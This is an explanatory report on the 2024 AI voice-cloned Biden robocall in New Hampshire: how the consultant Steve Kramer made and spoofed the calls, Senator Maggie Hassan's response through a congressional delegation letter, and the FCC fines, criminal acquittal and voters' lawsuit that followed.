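# Maggie Hassan's response to the 2024 fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire

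## What was the fake Biden robocall, and how was it traced?

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which President Joe Biden seemed to tell them to save their vote for November. It was a robocall, an automatically dialled call that plays a recording. The recording was a deepfake, audio made with AI so that a person seems to say something he did not. Copying a person's voice this way is called voice cloning. A political consultant named Steve Kramer had ordered the calls, but the public did not learn his name until a month later.

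Maggie Hassan, a Democratic US senator for New Hampshire, responded to the robocall in a letter signed with the state's three other members of Congress. She was governor from 2013 to 2016 and won her Senate seat in 2016 and 2022, according to NHAB's *Senator Maggie Hassan (D)*. She is the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee and sits on the Senate committees for finance, health and education, homeland security, and veterans' affairs, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan to serve as ranking member of Joint Economic Committee* (2025).

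### A primary without the president's name

Biden was missing from the ballot because of a dispute over which state would vote first. In 2022 he urged the Democratic National Committee to hold the first 2024 primary in South Carolina, where Black voters would have more say. The committee agreed in February 2023. WBUR (2023) reported that his campaign manager then wrote to the New Hampshire party that Biden was "obligated to comply" with the new rules. No sitting president had ever been absent from his party's primary ballot in the state, according to CBS News' *Biden will not appear on the primary ballot in New Hampshire*.

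New Hampshire law requires the state to hold the first primary, so it voted in January anyway. The result would not count toward the nomination, but it could still embarrass Biden because Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, was running against him. Local Democrats therefore asked voters to write in Biden's name, and a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums) raised about $1.5 million to help them, according to NPR's *Biden wins the New Hampshire primary* (2024). Biden's campaign kept its distance from the effort. Voters that week could reasonably have been unsure what the president wanted, so a message in his voice telling them not to bother voting was probably more believable than it would have been in an ordinary primary.

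### Making and sending the call

The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account of how Kramer carried out the robocall. In it, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks and broadcasting, fined him $6 million. The agency's investigators had emails, subpoenaed records and a recorded interview with Kramer.

On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to make about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew AI tools. Kramer told investigators that he wrote it himself and included "malarkey" because it is Biden's signature word and gets people's attention. The acquaintance ran the script through ElevenLabs, which turns text into speech in a chosen voice, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid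 the acquaintance $150.

This man, whom the FCC does not name, is Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who told his story in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). He said the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. He had already imitated Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer, apparently for automated polls of Republican voters, and he said he believed the campaigns involved had authorised the work.

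Later that Saturday, Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the recording and a list of voters, in a file whose title referred to Democrats and the February 2020 presidential primary. He wanted the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, finish by 8:45, and play to both live listeners and answering machines.

Kramer also needed a number to show on people's phones, and he wanted a New Hampshire one because people there would be more likely to pick up. He searched the election filings of a committee behind the write-in campaign, found its treasurer, and used her cellphone number. She was Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, and *‘What a bunch of malarkey’* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) identified her two days after the calls. Displaying a false number is called spoofing, and the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids it when the caller means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully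 obtain something of value. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last sentence telling listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. A different man's voice reads that sentence, as CNN's Steck and Kaczynski noted in *Fake Joe Biden robocall urges New Hampshire voters not to vote*.

By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, less than an hour after the planned start, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls.

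The recording begins with a complaint that Republicans were trying to draw Democratic and nonpartisan voters into their own primary. It then says, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election," and, a little later, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The FCC found several falsehoods in the message. Biden had not made the recording. Calling the number would not take anyone off a list, since Sullivan had no part in the calls. Voters also had no need to save their vote, because people who vote in the primary can vote again in November. The word "save" implies that voting in the primary would use up a person's November vote, though the script never states this outright.

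Kramer later relied on the script's opening, saying in CyberScoop's *Democratic operative behind Biden AI robocall says lawsuit won’t ‘get anywhere’* that he had only "told Democrats not to vote in the Republican primary". That reading is hard to defend because Democrats were voting on the same Tuesday, and the line about Tuesday makes no exception for their primary.

Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas firm under the same ownership. Life passed many of them to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, meaning the first phone company to put them onto the network. American phone companies attach a digital signature to calls, graded by how well they can vouch for the caller's right to use the number shown. Lingo gave the top grade to all 3,978 calls that its records then showed. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) against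 Lingo found that the company had relied on a one-page form that Life completed in 2021, and had never checked whether Life had any connection with Sullivan's number. The top grade made receiving phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

### From Sullivan's phone to Kramer

At about 6:17 p.m. a man called Sullivan to ask about a political call he had just received from her number. She dismissed it, but by eight o'clock, when she was at dinner, she had received ten more calls from strangers. She called one back and reached a woman who said that President Biden had phoned her and that the screen had shown the name of Sullivan's husband, who holds the account for Sullivan's phone. Sullivan went home. CyberScoop's *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024) reports that she and other party officials emailed supporters to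 warn them and alerted reporters. On Monday morning she complained to the state attorney general's office.

Some listeners thought the voice was really Biden's. Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who had planned to write in Biden's name, told Swenson and Weissert that she recognised his voice at once and at first thought someone had taken his words out of context. She then realised the call was a scam because the advice made no sense. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the recording and judged it a relatively low-quality fake.

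The New Hampshire Department of Justice responded within a day with *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), issued on January 22. In it, the attorney general's office said the message appeared to be artificial, spoofed, and an unlawful attempt to suppress votes. The office told voters to disregard the message, explained that voting in the primary does not prevent them from voting in November, and asked recipients to email what they had heard and when. The White House confirmed the same day that the call was fake.

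The number shown on caller ID belonged to a victim, so it couldn't lead investigators to the caller. They asked for tracebacks, in which the Industry Traceback Group, an industry body, follows a call back from one phone company to the next. The tracebacks led to Lingo and then to its customer, Life. On February 6, Attorney General John Formella named Life and a businessman, Walter Monk, as the source of the calls. His office ordered Life to stop violating the state law against deterring voters by deception and subpoenaed records from Life, Lingo and other companies, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

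The FCC sent Lingo its own cease-and-desist letter that day, and two days later confirmed that existing limits on artificial-voice calls cover cloned voices. By then, Lingo had suspended service to Life. Formella said his office was not ready to comment on a motive, according to NHPR's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden* (2024).

Life was the source only in that its equipment had sent the calls. A traceback can identify the customer who handed a call to the first phone company, but investigators needed subpoenas to learn who had hired that customer's sister firm. The FCC order cites Life's February 7 subpoena response for the fact that Kramer was the client, so federal investigators seem to have had his name more than two weeks before anyone published it.

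The public learned of Kramer's role on February 23, when NBC News published Carpenter's account, supported by text messages, call logs and payment records. Kramer admitted his role in a statement on Sunday, February 25, NBC Los Angeles reported. He gave interviews the next day, which the FCC uses as the date of his admission. The Phillips campaign had paid him about $260,000 for help getting on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. The campaign denounced the calls, and NBC News found no evidence that it had directed them. Kramer said he had acted alone and that the Texas companies did not know what he was doing.

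### How many calls, and did they keep anyone home?

For weeks, the only estimate was 5,000 to 25,000 calls. Nomorobo, a call-blocking service, extrapolated it from its own tracking data and told Steck and Kaczynski that 76 percent of the calls had gone to New Hampshire. Press reports and officials often presented the estimate as a number of voters. The later figure of 9,581 calls, a count taken from Life's answers to the FCC, is much more reliable, though it does not show how many people listened.

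The number of calls remains unsettled. Shortly before the FCC issued its notice against Lingo in May 2024, Lingo reported that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life showing Sullivan's number, more than the supposed total of 9,581. The FCC had no time to check this figure and left it out of its calculation. It still used 9,581 when it fined Kramer in September. Kramer's own figure was 5,000.

Nobody has measured the call's effect on turnout. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, told a US Senate subcommittee that it is "hard to know if any voters declined to vote" because of the call. He added, in the *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* (2024), that turnout set a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent president seeking a second term. The record turnout is weak evidence either way, since an organised write-in drive was bringing people to the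 polls and officials had issued a correction within a day.

Kramer cited Biden's easy win as proof that he had suppressed no votes. Biden received more than 79,000 write-in votes, according to NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024), and beat Phillips by 64 percent to 20, according to Citizens Count's *2024 NH Presidential Primary*. Those figures imply a margin of more than 50,000 votes, so the calls could not have changed the winner even if each of the 9,581 had lost Biden a vote. But they don't prove that nobody stayed home. Prosecutors later charged Kramer under the state's voter-suppression law, and a jury acquitted him. Their case did not depend on showing that anyone had stayed home, because the law covers attempts as well as successes.

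### Kramer's explanation

Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. He told Ramer (2024), in *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*, that he had worried since the 2022 midterm elections about campaigns misusing the technology, and that regulators were moving too slowly. He said he had made a New Year's resolution to act. He chose the Sunday before the primary because even people with little interest in politics would be watching. He estimated that he spent about $500 and generated $5 million worth of media coverage.

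Kramer's explanation for picking Sullivan fits this account fairly well. He told investigators that he chose her partly for her media contacts and knew that she "would blow it up". Someone who wanted to suppress votes quietly would probably not have put a former party chair's number on the call. But he gave that explanation on February 29, after he had been exposed, and his actions in January fit the account less well. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a link to a news story and wrote "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter told the Associated Press, in *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), that Kramer had also told him to delete their emails and act as if nothing had happened. In a court declaration cited by the FCC, Carpenter added that Kramer had assured him nobody could trace a spoofed call.

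Kramer said he had always meant to come forward, but only after the South Carolina primary. The Republican contest there fell on February 24, the day after Carpenter's story appeared, so the claim is hard to test. That plan would explain his month of silence much better than it explains the deleted emails, and the FCC concluded that he had not wanted to get caught.

The commission also found that Kramer had intended to keep people from voting, whatever his other aims. Even if he meant the call as a warning, it would have worked by deceiving the people who answered. Kramer acknowledged that some of them might feel disenfranchised, but told investigators he would not apologise to them.

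## What did Hassan say and do in 2024?

Hassan's only known comment on the robocall in 2024 is a letter that New Hampshire's four members of Congress sent on February 15, twenty-five days after the calls. Representative Chris Pappas led the letter, and Hassan, Senator Jeanne Shaheen and Representative Annie Kuster also signed it. It went to the FCC and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The Office of Congressman Chris Pappas published the full text in *Pappas Leads NH Delegation in Urging Further Coordination to Prevent AI Robocalls* (2024). Hassan's signature is good evidence that she endorsed each point, but it doesn't show that any of them was her idea.

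### The letter of February 15

In much of the letter, the four members of the delegation thanked the FCC. They praised its "swift work identifying the alleged origin of the robocall," its cease-and-desist letter to Lingo, and its work with the state attorney general's office. The day it sent the cease-and-desist letter, the FCC also issued an order strongly encouraging other phone companies not to carry suspicious traffic from Lingo, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Demands Entity Behind N.H. Robocalls Stop Illegal Effort* (2024).

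The delegation wrote that "the person or persons responsible for these calls have yet to be identified". That was true as far as the public knew, but the FCC, which the delegation was thanking, seems to have had Kramer's name already. The agency probably knew more about the case than the delegation did.

The four members of the delegation said they were deeply troubled by the robocall, which they called an "attempt at election interference and voter suppression." The attorney general's office had already made the same accusation. The delegation also worried that such calls "will only persist and advance" as technology improves.

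The delegation also applauded the FCC's February 8 ruling that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. They credited the ruling with "making these kinds of robocall scams illegal", which is slightly inaccurate. In a letter to two other senators that April, FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel (2024) wrote that voice cloning falls within the law's existing prohibitions, and that a caller may still use it with the recipient's prior express consent.

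The four made mild requests. They encouraged the FCC and FEC to "consider coordinating" to keep such calls from reaching the public, and to consider liaising with other agencies that have relevant expertise. They named the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. They set no deadline and did not ask either agency to report back. The agencies could have met the request with a few phone calls, and the public would not have known whether they had made them.

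Finally, the delegation agreed with the FCC that the agency "has the authority to police deepfake robocalls" and offered it more resources if it needed them to use that authority fully. Four members of Congress cannot fund an agency by themselves, so the offer amounted to a promise to support the FCC in budget decisions.

Their view of the FCC's authority has some support. Before the robocall, the agency was already planning an inquiry into AI and robocalls, and Rosenworcel (2023) had told senators that November that she would tell them if more powers would help. By September 2024 she was crediting the TCPA's wording with allowing the FCC to act on the New Hampshire calls, according to Communications Daily's *Rosenworcel* (2024), though she was defending her own agency's work.

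The FCC also faced difficulties other than legal authority. In December 2023, Rosenworcel (2023) told members of Congress that the agency was negotiating with the Treasury for information that could help it identify who is behind scam calls. It also wanted to stop scammers from registering new companies after enforcement had shut down their old ones. The delegation's offer of resources could have covered such help but mentioned no particular need.

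### No new law and no duties for AI companies

The four did not ask for a new law or propose duties for the companies that make voice-cloning tools. They referred to the toolmaker, ElevenLabs, only once and not by name, when they noted that "the online account used to generate the voice has been suspended".

How serious this omission was depends on whether one sees the problem as robocalls or deepfakes. If it was robocalls, the delegation's position was reasonable. The FCC had confirmed a week earlier that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act already covered AI voices, and it made sense to see how the agency used it. But the act covers only phone calls and texts, so it doesn't apply to a fake video of a candidate posted online.

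The advocacy group Public Citizen called on Congress to go further. In *NH Deepfake Indictment Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, its president, Robert Weissman, explained that New Hampshire could charge Kramer because the calls aimed to deter people from voting and because the state also bans impersonating a candidate on the phone. He contrasted this case with most political deepfakes. The delegation's letter does not address deepfakes outside phone calls.

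One short letter is weak evidence of what Hassan wanted from Congress, and she did support tougher penalties for robocalls. Her office announced her support for the DO NOT Call Act in *Senator Hassan, Colleagues Reintroduce Legislation to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls*. The release is undated but uses 2022 figures, so it probably came out within about a year before or after the robocall. The bill would allow prison sentences of up to one year for people who knowingly and willfully break the TCPA, and up to three years for scam robocalls. It would also raise the maximum penalty for falsifying caller ID.

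In her statement on the bill, Hassan mentioned irritation and lost money but not elections. All the measures in the release target callers rather than AI companies. She did write to voice-cloning companies in April 2026, but about scams, according to a Joint Economic Committee announcement.

### What the FEC could do

The FEC is an odd recipient for the letter. The delegation thanked both the FEC and the FCC, but every specific action it praised was the FCC's. The FEC does not regulate phone networks, and its powers over deepfakes were narrow.

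The most relevant provision bans "fraudulent misrepresentation". It bars federal candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party, according to a letter from House members published by Representative Adam Schiff's office.

The robocall's content fits this description fairly well, since the recording was presented as Biden urging his supporters not to vote for him that Tuesday. But the FEC would also have had to show that a candidate, or someone working for one, was responsible. Kramer had worked for the Phillips campaign but said he had acted alone. The ban probably did not cover him unless the FEC could show that he had acted as the campaign's agent, and it does not cover someone with no tie to any candidate.

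There was also a dispute about whether the ban applied to AI. Public Citizen had petitioned the FEC to confirm that the ban covers deceptive AI in campaign advertisements, and in 2023 the commission at first declined to ask for public comment. Schiff and two Democratic senators, Ben Ray Luján and Amy Klobuchar, then led a letter urging the FEC to reconsider, according to *Luján, Schiff, Klobuchar Lead Bicameral Letter Urging FEC to Reconsider AI Decision*, from Luján's office. The day after the robocall, Public Citizen renewed its demand for rules, Common Dreams reported. The FEC eventually took comments, but in September 2024 it decided against a new rule, reasoning that the existing ban applies whatever technology a person uses.

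That answer settled what counts as misrepresentation but did not expand the short list of people the ban covers. The New Hampshire delegation could have backed the petition in February but did not mention it. Kuster later joined other House Democrats in supporting a different approach, an FCC rule requiring political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

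No reply to the delegation from either agency is known. Rosenworcel explained the AI-voice ruling in a letter to Luján and Senator Mark Kelly, who had written in support of it. She described agreements with 48 state attorneys general to fight robocalls, but did not mention the FEC. So the FCC was coordinating with other authorities that spring, but there is no sign that it had taken up the delegation's suggestion.

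### Who asked for an investigation

Two other members of Congress asked the US Justice Department to investigate the robocall, each in a letter of their own. Hassan signed neither.

The first was Joseph Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Administration Committee. Morelle (2024) wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland on January 22, the day after the calls, and asked the Justice Department to investigate immediately. He sent a copy to the US attorney for New Hampshire and offered to work on legislation if Congress could help law enforcement better detect and prevent such attacks. The department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *Top House Democrat seeks DOJ probe of AI-generated Biden robocalls*.

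Shaheen wrote to Garland and to Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, on February 6. She asked for far more in this letter than in the one she signed with Hassan nine days later. Shaheen (2024) urged the Justice Department to investigate whether the calls violated federal laws, including the Voting Rights Act, and to work with the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission on whether the calls had broken laws that those two agencies enforce. She wanted the inquiry to cover possible foreign threats, with help from the NSA and the military's Cyber Command if necessary. She also asked CISA to help develop ways to track and disrupt AI-made misinformation, and asked both CISA and the Justice Department for periodic updates.

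Shaheen also asked the Justice Department to tell her about any "statutory gaps" that kept federal agencies from punishing people who use deepfakes to disrupt elections. Her request was consistent with the delegation's view that the FCC already had the authority it needed. The FCC's ruling, which came out between the two letters, concerned only phone calls, while Shaheen was asking about deepfakes of every kind. Hassan may have shared Shaheen's wish for a federal investigation, but nothing from 2024 shows her expressing it.

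Hassan made no known statement of her own in January, or on May 23, when prosecutors announced Kramer's indictment. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists the charges as felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. The FCC announced the same day that it was seeking fines of $6 million from Kramer and $2 million from Lingo, NHPR (2024) reported, and Hassan has no known comment on those either. She may well have said something in a social media post or local interview that is now hard to find, so it would be wrong to claim that she stayed silent. It would also be wrong to credit her with a demand that Shaheen or Morelle made.

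Hassan's committee assignments partly explain this. Scanlan, the secretary of state, testified about the robocall in April before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Hassan does not sit on.

### Hassan's earlier questions about deepfakes

Hassan had been asking about deepfakes for more than five years before the robocall. On October 10, 2018, she questioned Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, at a hearing of the Senate's homeland security committee. She wanted to make sure the bureau had the authority and tools to deal with deepfakes, according to NHPR's *Sen. Hassan Questions FBI Director On 'Deepfakes'* (2018). Her example was a fake video of a senior official, such as the defense secretary, making invented statements about other countries. She warned that it could set off mass protests, provoke foreign governments into rash decisions and move stock markets. Wray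 called the subject a "topic of great concern" and said some of the bureau's technical staff were already working on it.

She returned to the subject on May 16, 2023, when the same committee held a hearing on the government's use of AI. Her main witness was Lynne Parker, the first director of the National AI Initiative Office. Parker had left in August 2022 and the government had not replaced her. Hassan asked about the vacancy and the need for a national strategy on AI safeguards. She also questioned Taka Ariga, the chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office, about safety risks, according to *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government’s role* (Nashua Telegraph, 2023). Hassan is due to become the committee's chair, according to *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (Ganley and Shanahan, 2026).

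Hassan cited a 2022 deepfake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender to Russia. She said that "in the hands of our adversaries deepfakes pose a really significant threat", according to Manchester Ink Link's *D.C. Homeland Security committee Q&A with Sen. Hassan*. Parker suggested embedding watermarks in videos to show where they came from. Earlier that month, Hassan had led colleagues in warning that scammers could use tools such as ChatGPT to write persuasive messages tailored to their victims.

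The robocall was very different from the danger Hassan had described. She had spoken of foreign adversaries and given examples of videos with international consequences. The robocall was a cheap audio deepfake that an American political consultant ordered to target voters in her own state. Watermarks would not have helped the people who answered, because a listener cannot check for one during a call.

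The February letter most resembles Hassan's 2018 question to Wray about whether an agency had the power and the means to act. This time, she and her colleagues were satisfied that the power existed and offered to help with the means. They did not take up the national strategy or the watermarks that she and Parker had discussed nine months earlier.

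## Did the fines and prosecutions hold?

The fines and prosecutions mostly did not hold. The FCC fined Steve Kramer $6 million in September 2024, but he has said he will not pay, and there is no known lawsuit to collect the money as of December 2026. A jury acquitted him on every count at his criminal trial in June 2025. Three voters won a civil judgment against him that November after he failed to take part in the case, and he has said he will not pay that either. The only penalty the government is known to have collected is $1 million from Lingo Telecom.

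### What the ruling on AI voices requires

The FCC's ruling of February 8, 2024, which Hassan and her colleagues praised a week later, was narrower than the agency's publicity suggested. The FCC (2024) announced in a headline that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The next day, the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that such calls remain legal if the caller follows the TCPA's rules.

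The TCPA does not define an "artificial" or a "prerecorded" voice. The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), treats both cloned voices and voices that software invents from scratch as artificial because no person is speaking. A company cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its AI is as good as a live agent.

Callers who use an AI voice need the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency or where the FCC has made an exemption. Consent must be in writing if the call advertises or sells something. The message must identify at the start who is responsible for it, and a sales call must also give people a way to stop further calls.

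Campaigns need prior consent to make automated calls to mobile phones, but the restrictions on landlines mainly cover advertising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). FCC exemptions let a campaign play a recorded political message to a landline without consent up to three times in 30 days. The TCPA would therefore allow a campaign to call landlines with an AI copy of its own candidate's voice, provided the message identified who was behind it.

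The ruling probably changed little for calls like Kramer's, because he sent a recording and the TCPA already covered prerecorded voices, whether human or machine-generated. The meaning of "artificial" matters more for software that talks to people live.

The FCC was already heading toward this conclusion before the robocall. In November 2023, it said that voice cloning appeared to fall under the act. On January 16, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial, and no commenter disagreed. The FCC ruling's main benefit was certainty. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks wrote in an attached statement that state attorneys general should have certainty wherever the agency could provide it.

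### How the FCC arrived at $6 million

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, so the fine rests on his use of Kathy Sullivan's phone number. The agency did not use the TCPA against him or accuse Lingo of breaking it, as telecommunications lawyer Yaron Dori noted in *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

A violation of that act did not require an AI voice. The FCC could have fined Kramer in the same way if he had hired a human impressionist and displayed Sullivan's number, but the act would not have applied if he had used the cloned voice and displayed his own number.

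The agency did not explain why it left the TCPA out. It had used that law in 2023 to fine John Burkman and Jacob Wohl about $5.1 million for robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. A likely reason is that spoofing was easier to prove. Every one of Kramer's calls showed the same false number, and he had told investigators that he chose it deliberately. Consent and the type of phone would have varied by recipient.

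The FCC still had to show that Kramer had one of the intentions named in the Truth in Caller ID Act, and it found that he intended both to defraud and to cause harm. A person suing for fraud normally has to show that they relied on the falsehood, but the FCC does not require this under the act, so it did not need to find a voter who had stayed home. It found that Kramer meant to harm voters by talking them out of voting, and to harm Sullivan by causing a stream of confused strangers to call her. It treated the cloned voice as evidence that he wanted to deceive people.

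It also affected the size of the fine. The FCC began with $1,000 per call, its usual figure in mass-spoofing cases. It then doubled this on the grounds that Kramer had acted intentionally and egregiously and had caused substantial harm, and it named his misuse of AI as a further reason for a heavier penalty. Staff checked a sample of 3,000 calls and confirmed that Sullivan's number appeared on each one:

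$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19.2 million. The legal maximum was much higher, at $14,067 per violation, or about $42 million for the 3,000 sampled calls. The FCC explained that checking every call can take a long time, and that a fine based on a sample is enough to punish and deter.

Kramer did not contest any of this. He confirmed by email in May 2024 that he had received the notice proposing the fine, but sent no substantive reply.

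### Does Kramer have to pay?

The commissioners approved the fine four to one, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine for Election Interference Deepfake Robocalls*. Nathan Simington, a Republican, dissented and gave no reason.

Simington almost certainly dissented because he objected to the way the FCC imposes fines in general. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024) reports that Simington then said, in a case about Hot Wheels toy advertisements, that he would dissent from every FCC fine until the agency had worked out what the decision meant for its own powers. When a reporter asked about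 two of his other unexplained dissents, a spokesperson pointed to the same statement, according to Radio World's *Simington Dissents Are Due to Concern Over FCC’s Forfeitures*.

His earlier vote supports this explanation. In May, a month before *Jarkesy*, he joined the other four commissioners in proposing the fine against Kramer (FCC, 2024).

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one, in a case that phone companies had brought over fines for their handling of customers' location data. But its reasoning left the fines much weaker than they had looked. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC may fine people without a jury because its orders do not bind anyone. The agency cannot seize the money. An unpaid fine earns no interest, and the FCC cannot hold it against the person in other proceedings unless a court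 has ordered payment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026), the justices viewed the orders as merely statements of what the FCC thinks.

To make Kramer pay, the Justice Department would have to sue him and win. Until it does, he is free to ignore the fine. He could ask for a jury, which would weigh the evidence afresh and would not have to defer to the FCC's findings. When the FCC fined him, Rosenworcel warned people who make such calls that "we will find you and you will pay," but her agency had no power to force payment.

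The department has until September 2029, five years from the date of the order, to bring a case. It would have strong evidence, since Kramer described in a recorded interview how he picked Sullivan's number. Kramer could still dispute his intent by telling a jury that he had only wanted to warn the country about AI.

The government has a poor record of collecting such fines. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2023, neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed that year. The department often decides that other cases matter more or cannot find the people responsible, though Kramer would be easy to find.

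In one encouraging precedent, the FCC fined an Idaho man, Scott Rhodes, in 2021 for thousands of spoofed robocalls, and the government took him to court. In 2024, three years after the fine, the court imposed a penalty of nearly $10 million and an injunction, which the Justice Department announced in *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*. Only a little over two years have passed since the order against Kramer, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the government has given up.

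### Why Lingo paid

The FCC had more success with Lingo. In May 2024 it proposed fining the company $2 million for breaking the caller ID authentication rules, known as STIR/SHAKEN, by giving Kramer's calls the top grade without checking the number.

Lingo denied wrongdoing, telling Fortune (2024) that it had no part in producing the calls and that its actions "complied with all applicable federal regulations and industry standards."

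Simington thought this was partly right. In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, Simington (2024) wrote that the FCC had left the details of customer checks to an industry group, and that Lingo had probably met that group's standards. He thought the agency was inventing a stricter rule while punishing Lingo for breaking it, and that other phone companies still could not tell what they had to do. He supported the action anyway, because he thought some cases were urgent enough to justify it, but he said the FCC should begin writing clear rules at once. His criticism is fair, though it is hard to feel much sympathy for Lingo, which vouched for a stranger's phone number based on a one-page form.

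In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million, half the proposed sum. It agreed to check more carefully the identities of its customers and of the companies that pass calls to it, and to verify more thoroughly the information both give it. According to Dori, this was the first time the FCC had taken action against a company for breaking these authentication rules. In September, Rosenworcel said Lingo had paid the $1 million.

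Lingo had much more to lose than Kramer by defying the agency. In February, the FCC had told all other American phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. A phone company cannot survive for long if others refuse its calls. The FCC has no comparable power over a political consultant like Kramer.

The clear rules that Simington wanted were slow to arrive. On April 30, 2026, the FCC proposed closing gaps in its requirement that originating providers know their customers, with penalties for each illegal call. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) said that some providers "do the bare minimum (or worse)". Two days earlier, the FCC (2026) had announced a companion proposal to remove phone companies from US networks when they enable illegal robocalls. Carr's statement does not mention New Hampshire, but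 the proposals address the weakness that let Kramer's calls through with a top grade.

### The criminal trial

New Hampshire prosecutors announced more than two dozen charges against Kramer in May 2024. Sullivan told Fortune she hoped he was learning "there is a steep price for trying to rig an election."

The state combined most of the charges into a single trial on 22 counts. Eleven were felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison. The other eleven were misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to a year in jail. Kramer had already admitted arranging the calls, so the verdict depended on whether the state's election laws covered them.

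His lawyers argued that the 2024 primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that the voter-suppression law therefore did not apply. Prosecutors had tried to keep the party's dispute over the primary out of the trial, but the judge allowed evidence about it. She also agreed to tell jurors that the state had held a presidential primary as the law defines one, though they did not have to accept this.

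On the impersonation counts, the defence correctly pointed out that Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the New Hampshire primary and that the recording never gave his name. Only the voice and the word "malarkey" indicated who was supposed to be speaking.

On June 13, 2025, the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Jurors do not give reasons, so we cannot know whether they accepted these arguments, believed he meant to warn people, or had some other doubt. The first argument seems legally weak, because the state ran the election under its own statute and counted the votes. The argument about Biden's candidacy is stronger, because the law forbids impersonating a candidate and Biden had chosen not to run in the New Hampshire primary.

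The verdict is a poor guide to what would happen after a similar call in an ordinary election, because both arguments depended on circumstances that rarely arise. A consultant who cloned the voice of someone on the ballot, in a primary that the party recognised, could use neither argument. Still, the acquittal is discouraging for anyone who hoped existing law would be enough, since prosecutors had two state laws that seemed to fit the call and a defendant who admitted what he had done.

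### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters who received the call sued Kramer and the companies in federal court in March 2024. They brought claims under the TCPA, New Hampshire election law and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

The most ambitious claim was under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing anyone for voting or trying to vote, or attempting to do so. The objection is that the recording contained a lie in a friendly voice but no threat, and that deceiving people is not the same as intimidating them. The voters answered that the message made people afraid by suggesting they would lose their vote in November if they voted on Tuesday. In a July 2024 filing, the Justice Department supported a broad reading of the section, arguing that robocalls can intimidate or coerce voters through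 deception.

That reading is somewhat persuasive, since people can be frightened out of voting without any mention of violence. But it gives the word "threaten" a very broad meaning. If every false statement that discouraged voting counted as intimidation, the section would be a general ban on election lies, which Congress did not write.

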